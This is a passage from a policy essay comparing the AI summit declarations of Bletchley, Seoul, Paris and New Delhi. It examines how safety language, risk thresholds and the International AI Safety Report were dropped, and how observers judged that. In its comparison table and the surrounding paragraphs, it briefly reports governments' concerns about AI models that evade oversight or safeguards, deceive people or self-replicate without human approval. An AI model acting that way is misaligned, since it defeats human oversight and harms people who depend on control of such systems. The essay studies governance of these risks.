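| Inclusion | In the title and the priorities | Affordable access to AI for all countries; the word "inclusive" does not appear |
| Safety | A paragraph on "Trust and Safety" that commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits | A section on "Secure and Trusted AI"; the word "safety" does not appear |

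The New Delhi statement uses the word "voluntary" ten times, compared with once in the Paris statement. Its signatories recognised the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation, whereas the Paris signatories had listed safety among the questions for a global reflection. MeriTalk, a news site on US government technology, noted that this fitted the Trump administration's position well.

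Although its wording changed, the declaration still favours wider access to AI for poorer countries, open-source applications, training for workers and lower energy use. This suggests that in Paris the Americans objected less to practical help for developing countries than to the language around it and the role for international bodies. Kratsios himself offered such help in New Delhi, through finance and technical volunteers for countries that buy American AI. However, the drafters had simultaneously dropped nearly everything the Americans reportedly disliked, so it is impossible to tell from the signature which item had mattered most.

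Brookings interprets the American endorsement as a possible sign of openness to voluntary, non-binding cooperation. The Paris Statement was also non-binding, so such openness alone cannot explain the change. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in Dawn that American support showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, thought the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that the most important thing was to have any at all.

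The United Kingdom refused the Paris text because it had too little on global governance and national security, yet it signed the New Delhi text, as did the United States this time. The New Delhi text has nothing on global governance, and its passage on security is about the security of AI systems, with only a remark that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important. By the standard the government had set in Paris, it should have refused again.

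The EU went through the same internal procedure as before. On 13 February, the secretariat sent governments the text in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). That text matches the published version apart from small corrections. Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen endorsed the declaration for the Union. According to the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026), the endorsement reaffirmed the EU's commitment to "strengthening global AI governance". Kratsios had rejected global AI governance altogether at the same summit, but his government also endorsed the declaration.

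## What the Statement leaves out on safety and how observers judged it

Britain complained that the Statement has too little on security, and its passages on safety are short. "Safe" appears in two lists of adjectives, one in paragraph 2 and one in the second priority of paragraph 3. In paragraph 4 the signatories call for a "global reflection" on a list of topics that starts with "questions of safety" and also includes innovation, gender equality and intellectual property. In paragraph 5 they tie the benefits of AI to "advancing Trust and Safety" but only "note" the earlier voluntary commitments. The word "risks" appears once, in the pledge on information integrity.

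### Three summits compared

Caroli's count of 11 signatories refers to the leaders' declaration from the Seoul summit. The next day, ministers agreed a longer text that goes into detail on safety, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The table compares this statement with the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) and with the Prime Minister of Canada's copy of the Paris text.

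| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named risks | "Catastrophic" harm; cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation | Chemical and biological weapons; models that evade oversight | Information integrity |
| Loss of control | "Issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Deception, manipulation, self-replication without human approval | Nothing |
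| Risk thresholds | Nothing | Proposals due before Paris | Nothing |
| Testing of models | Developers responsible for safety testing; governments to build tools for it | Outside evaluations; shared guidelines from AI safety institutes | Nothing, apart from "audit" among the platform's fields of work |
| Next steps on safety | A research network; another summit in 2024 | Final safety report and threshold proposals before Paris | "Keep addressing" risks to information integrity; continue work on transparency |

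The earlier Bletchley and Seoul texts were no more binding than the Paris one, and most of their verbs are noncommittal too. But they show what the governments feared. The Seoul ministers worried about a model that could help a group without state backing obtain a biological weapon, or one that could evade its safeguards, deceive people and copy itself. The Bletchley text also includes a working definition of "frontier" AI.

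Neither the Bletchley text nor the Paris text uses the word "existential". The Bletchley text also deals with more everyday harms than its reputation suggests. It lists fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and data protection among the matters that governments need to address. The Paris text uses none of those terms, although its references to human rights and consumer protection cover some of the same issues.

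### The missing thresholds

A risk threshold is a level of danger above which a model would be unacceptable without extra safeguards. The Seoul ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify such thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals" to consider before the Paris summit. The UK government presented this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds.

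The EU was part of the agreement. The opening paragraph names "the representative of the European Union" after the ministers of 27 countries, and Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* lists the EU among the signatories. France, which was to host the next summit, also signed. China attended but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

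The thresholds were missing from the Statement nearly nine months later, and from the drafts of 30 January and 7 February. Before the summit, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, had proposed only that countries in Paris "jointly take first steps" towards international thresholds, which suggests that it knew of no finished proposals.

Strictly, the governments broke no promise, because the ministers had stated only an "ambition" and never said that the summit would adopt anything. They may also have worked on thresholds in private. But the Statement welcomes an energy observatory that another organisation was building, so it could also have mentioned any progress on thresholds. It doesn't, and it sets no new date. Most likely the governments had let the aim lapse. Of the 27 countries that stated it in Seoul, 21 are on the Canadian list of Paris signatories, as is the EU.

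Companies did better at keeping the commitments they made in Seoul. Leading developers had promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, describing the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model is too dangerous. Many complied, CSIS reports, but none presented its framework at the summit. The blogger Zvi writes in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* that all the major Western developers had a framework by then, though the quality varied. He thought Microsoft's was better than expected, while xAI's still had "draft" on every page. In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet complain that the programme included no follow-up with the companies. The Statement also doesn't mention which companies had kept their commitments.

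### The International AI Safety Report

The first International AI Safety Report, another project that began at Bletchley, was finished on time. It came out on 29 January 2025, the day before the date on the leaked draft. Its chair was Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement from Bengio's institute in Montreal, describes a team of 96 experts nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The Seoul ministers had written that they looked forward to the report ahead of Paris. But the Statement, which the EU signed two weeks after the report came out, "doesn't even mention" it, as the academic Ali Knott points out in *Paris AI Summit summary*.

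Accounts of the International AI Safety Report's reception in Paris differ. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* criticises the organisers for pushing it into a back room as a side event, and Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls the same in his commentary for RUSI. The UK government, which provided the report's secretariat, lists it as presented "at the AI Action Summit in Paris". Both descriptions can be true. Bengio spoke about the report at the ENS, a Paris university, as scientists gathered for the summit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *International report warns against loss of control over AI*. On the second day he presented it at a conference that Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank, ran with Microsoft and others. Neither talk was part of the leaders' session.

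Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, praised the report in a UK government press release and wanted the work to continue "in the long term", which makes the report's absence from the Statement more surprising. Timing does not explain the omission well, since the organisers were still adding footnotes in February. The views of Anne Bouverot, who was in charge of the summit, may explain more. Transformer reported that she had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence".

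### The critics

Experts on catastrophic risk were the harshest critics. Stuart Russell called the failure to address such risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", and Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, found the text "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute, said it lacked anything concrete on technical research or on government testing of models. All three were commenting on the leaked draft, whose paragraph on safety is the same in the final version. An unnamed expert told Transformer that a better text would have declared that governments intended to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at nearly all mental work) within a few years.

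Max Tegmark, a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, said that "appeasing words that lack substance" were a step backwards. *'Devoid of any meaning'*, a Euronews article by Pascale Davies, also quotes his claim that "this weakness led countries not to sign". The claim is at most half right, because it fits Britain's official reason for not signing, but the United States, which also did not sign, had reportedly insisted on leaving existential risk out.

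Tegmark's Future of Life Institute had called on countries not to sign, according to CSIS, because the text was extremely vague and lacked ambition. A month later, in its *Meet PERCEY* newsletter, the institute described the American and British refusals as "another miss" for cooperation. These positions are consistent only if the institute had hoped that a refusal would force a stronger text. Among other safety advocates, Peter Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, was glad that the two countries had not signed, and Zvi judged the Statement "actively worse than nothing".

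Zvi overstates the case. Paragraph 5 mentions both transparency and previous commitments, which he says the text leaves out, and the Statement doesn't stop anyone from testing models or negotiating thresholds. The judgment "worse than nothing" is easier to defend as a point about precedent. If the third summit in a series drops the main subject of the first two, later hosts can treat that subject as optional, and the New Delhi text suggests that India did. Stephen Casper, whose reaction Zvi reprints, compared Paris to a climate summit whose agreement left out climate change.

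Researchers who work on harms that AI already causes were dissatisfied too. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, told Euronews that the text "doesn't adequately speak to the sort of real-world risks and harms" familiar to the field. He also wanted more on smaller countries' access to computing power and on fairer terms of trade with large technology companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute first criticised the text before it was official, in UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration 'not strong enough' says Lovelace Institute*. The institute's director, Gaia Marcus, then told Computer Weekly that there were "no tools to ensure tech companies are held accountable for harms" and that the text failed to build on earlier safety commitments. She was more positive about the coalition for sustainable AI and the new foundation.

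The only risk the Statement named was to information integrity. In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders welcomed the pledge on this issue, which the Seoul declaration had lacked, but saw no concrete measures behind it.

People who worry about extinction and those who worry about biased hiring software often accuse each other of distracting governments, but both groups found the same gap in the Statement. This is evidence against the idea that the drafters left out distant dangers to make room for present ones.

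Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique told Euronews that words in the Statement such as "sustainable" and "inclusive" are "devoid of any meaning" without a shared understanding of them. On fundamental rights, she said, the signatories had "just committed to talking more". Without an agreed meaning for "inclusive", nobody can show that a government has failed to make AI inclusive.

Some critics were judging the summit rather than the Statement. In a much-quoted response that does not mention the signed text, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote that the next summit should not "repeat this missed opportunity". He wanted governments to enforce the transparency of companies' safety plans and help measure dangers such as cyberattacks, and he wanted democracies to stay ahead in AI. Bengio's remark that "the summit missed this opportunity", in Axios' *"Don't miss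 out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025), was also about the event. Amba Kak and Myers West of the AI Now Institute attacked the prominence of military AI on the agenda, a subject the Statement does not cover.

### The defence

In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green called the Statement "a welcome shift away" from safety rhetoric about existential threats and towards sustainability, human rights, inclusivity and the future of work. But they considered the summit a missed opportunity because the leading democracies had failed to agree on how to regulate AI.

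The earlier texts don't support so sharp a contrast. The Seoul ministers had already covered low-power chips, retraining for workers and help for developing countries in the same document that addressed biological weapons. The Paris Statement added the two observatories and the platform, and put more weight on market concentration. An article on the website of eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on e-commerce, praises the Statement for treating concentration as a risk in its own right. The point is fair, though it rests on a single phrase.

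Nick Moës, who runs the AI governance group The Future Society, called the energy observatory an "important step forward" and the platform "promising". The observatory has justified his praise better than the platform has, but neither deals with dangerous capabilities, and Moës also asked for "stronger international efforts to guard against systemic risks". Mike Bracken defended the summit by arguing that institutions and money matter far more than a communiqué. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, told Axios that the right people were in Paris having the right conversations. Both are reasons to value the summit regardless of what the Statement contained.

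Ó hÉigeartaigh, a strong critic of Paris, also offers the best argument for leaving frontier safety out of such texts. In his view, forcing extreme risks, inclusion and economic growth into one declaration produces "watered down outputs" on all of them. He proposes a separate, narrower process for security, run with technical experts and limited to the most advanced models. The United States might accept this more readily because it would not involve broad regulation. Britain and the United States could begin with joint testing and bring in allies later, while a country such as Singapore mediated with China. Campos and Touzet mention a related proposal from an Oxford report to split future summits into one track for frontier AI and another for public benefits.

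The Seoul text shows that a broad declaration can be specific about danger. But its specific wording did not keep the work on thresholds going, which supports Ó hÉigeartaigh. His plan would excuse the Paris drafters for leaving out frontier safety only if they had handed the subject to someone else. The Statement's list of upcoming events includes no forum for frontier safety, and the drafters did not mention the existing network of AI safety institutes.

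The EU can also be defended on the ground that its safety rules are in the AI Act and do not depend on a summit text. In *The Paris Summit*, a commentary for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, Giulia Torchio (2025) found "no substantial commitments to AI safety" in the Statement and urged Europe to hold to its own laws. Campos and Touzet saw promise in the drafts of the code of practice under the Act. This defence holds for people in the EU, whose protection the Statement did not reduce. It is weaker when applied to the purpose of the summits, which was to get countries to agree on dangers that cross borders, because European law cannot settle what the United States and China regard as a severe risk.

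### Whether weak wording won signatures

Galissaire said that when so many countries draft a text together, they look for the "smallest common denominator" and often end up with platitudes. If so, one would expect the weaker text to have brought in governments that had balked at the stronger ones.

The lists offer little sign of that. Of the 58 countries on the Canadian list, 27 are members of the EU, which had joined both earlier texts. Another 18 had themselves joined the Bletchley declaration, the Seoul ministerial statement or both. The other 13 were newcomers: Armenia, Cambodia, Djibouti, Kazakhstan, Monaco, Morocco, Norway, Senegal, Serbia, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican. Bletchley was a small summit by design, so most of them had probably never had the chance to sign, and Norway seems very unlikely to have refused a sentence about biological weapons. China had accepted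 mentions of "catastrophic" harm and issues of control at Bletchley but did not join the Seoul ministers' text, which is the best evidence that detailed safety language can deter a country from signing.

Despite these gains, six countries that had joined both earlier texts are missing: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. The first four may not have refused to sign, but the United Kingdom and the United States certainly did. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, those two countries are home to most of the leading companies working on AGI. If the organisers left out existential risk to please Washington, it did not secure an American signature. They could have restored stronger language once the American refusal looked likely, although the EU had already voted on a fixed text by then.

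The wider support therefore came mostly from inviting more participants. The United States and the United Kingdom did sign in New Delhi, where the statement contained even less on safety.

### Judgements since the summit

Later evidence has made the omission look worse. The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, concluded that AI capabilities had "continued to improve rapidly, especially in mathematics, coding, and autonomous operation". The Seoul ministers had wanted more data on autonomous operation when they wrote about models that evade oversight. The EU again had a nominee on the report's advisory panel.

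Russell had not softened his view by then either. He told Fortune (2026) that he had come to the New Delhi summit because "it really helps if each of the governments understand this issue". Fortune reported his concern about the lack of regulatory restraint alongside analysts' forecast that American companies would invest more than $600 billion in AI that year.

Some campaigners now want the EU to lead without the United States. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* describes an event with members of the European Parliament, one of whom, Brando Benifei, called loss of control "a real threat". Maxime Fournes of PauseAI argued there that the Paris climate agreement and the GDPR had both succeeded despite American resistance or absence. The comparison is generous, since the GDPR is a law with fines and the climate agreement is a treaty.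 But in February 2025 dozens of governments, including China's, were ready to sign a text with the EU and without the United States, although that text does not address loss of control.
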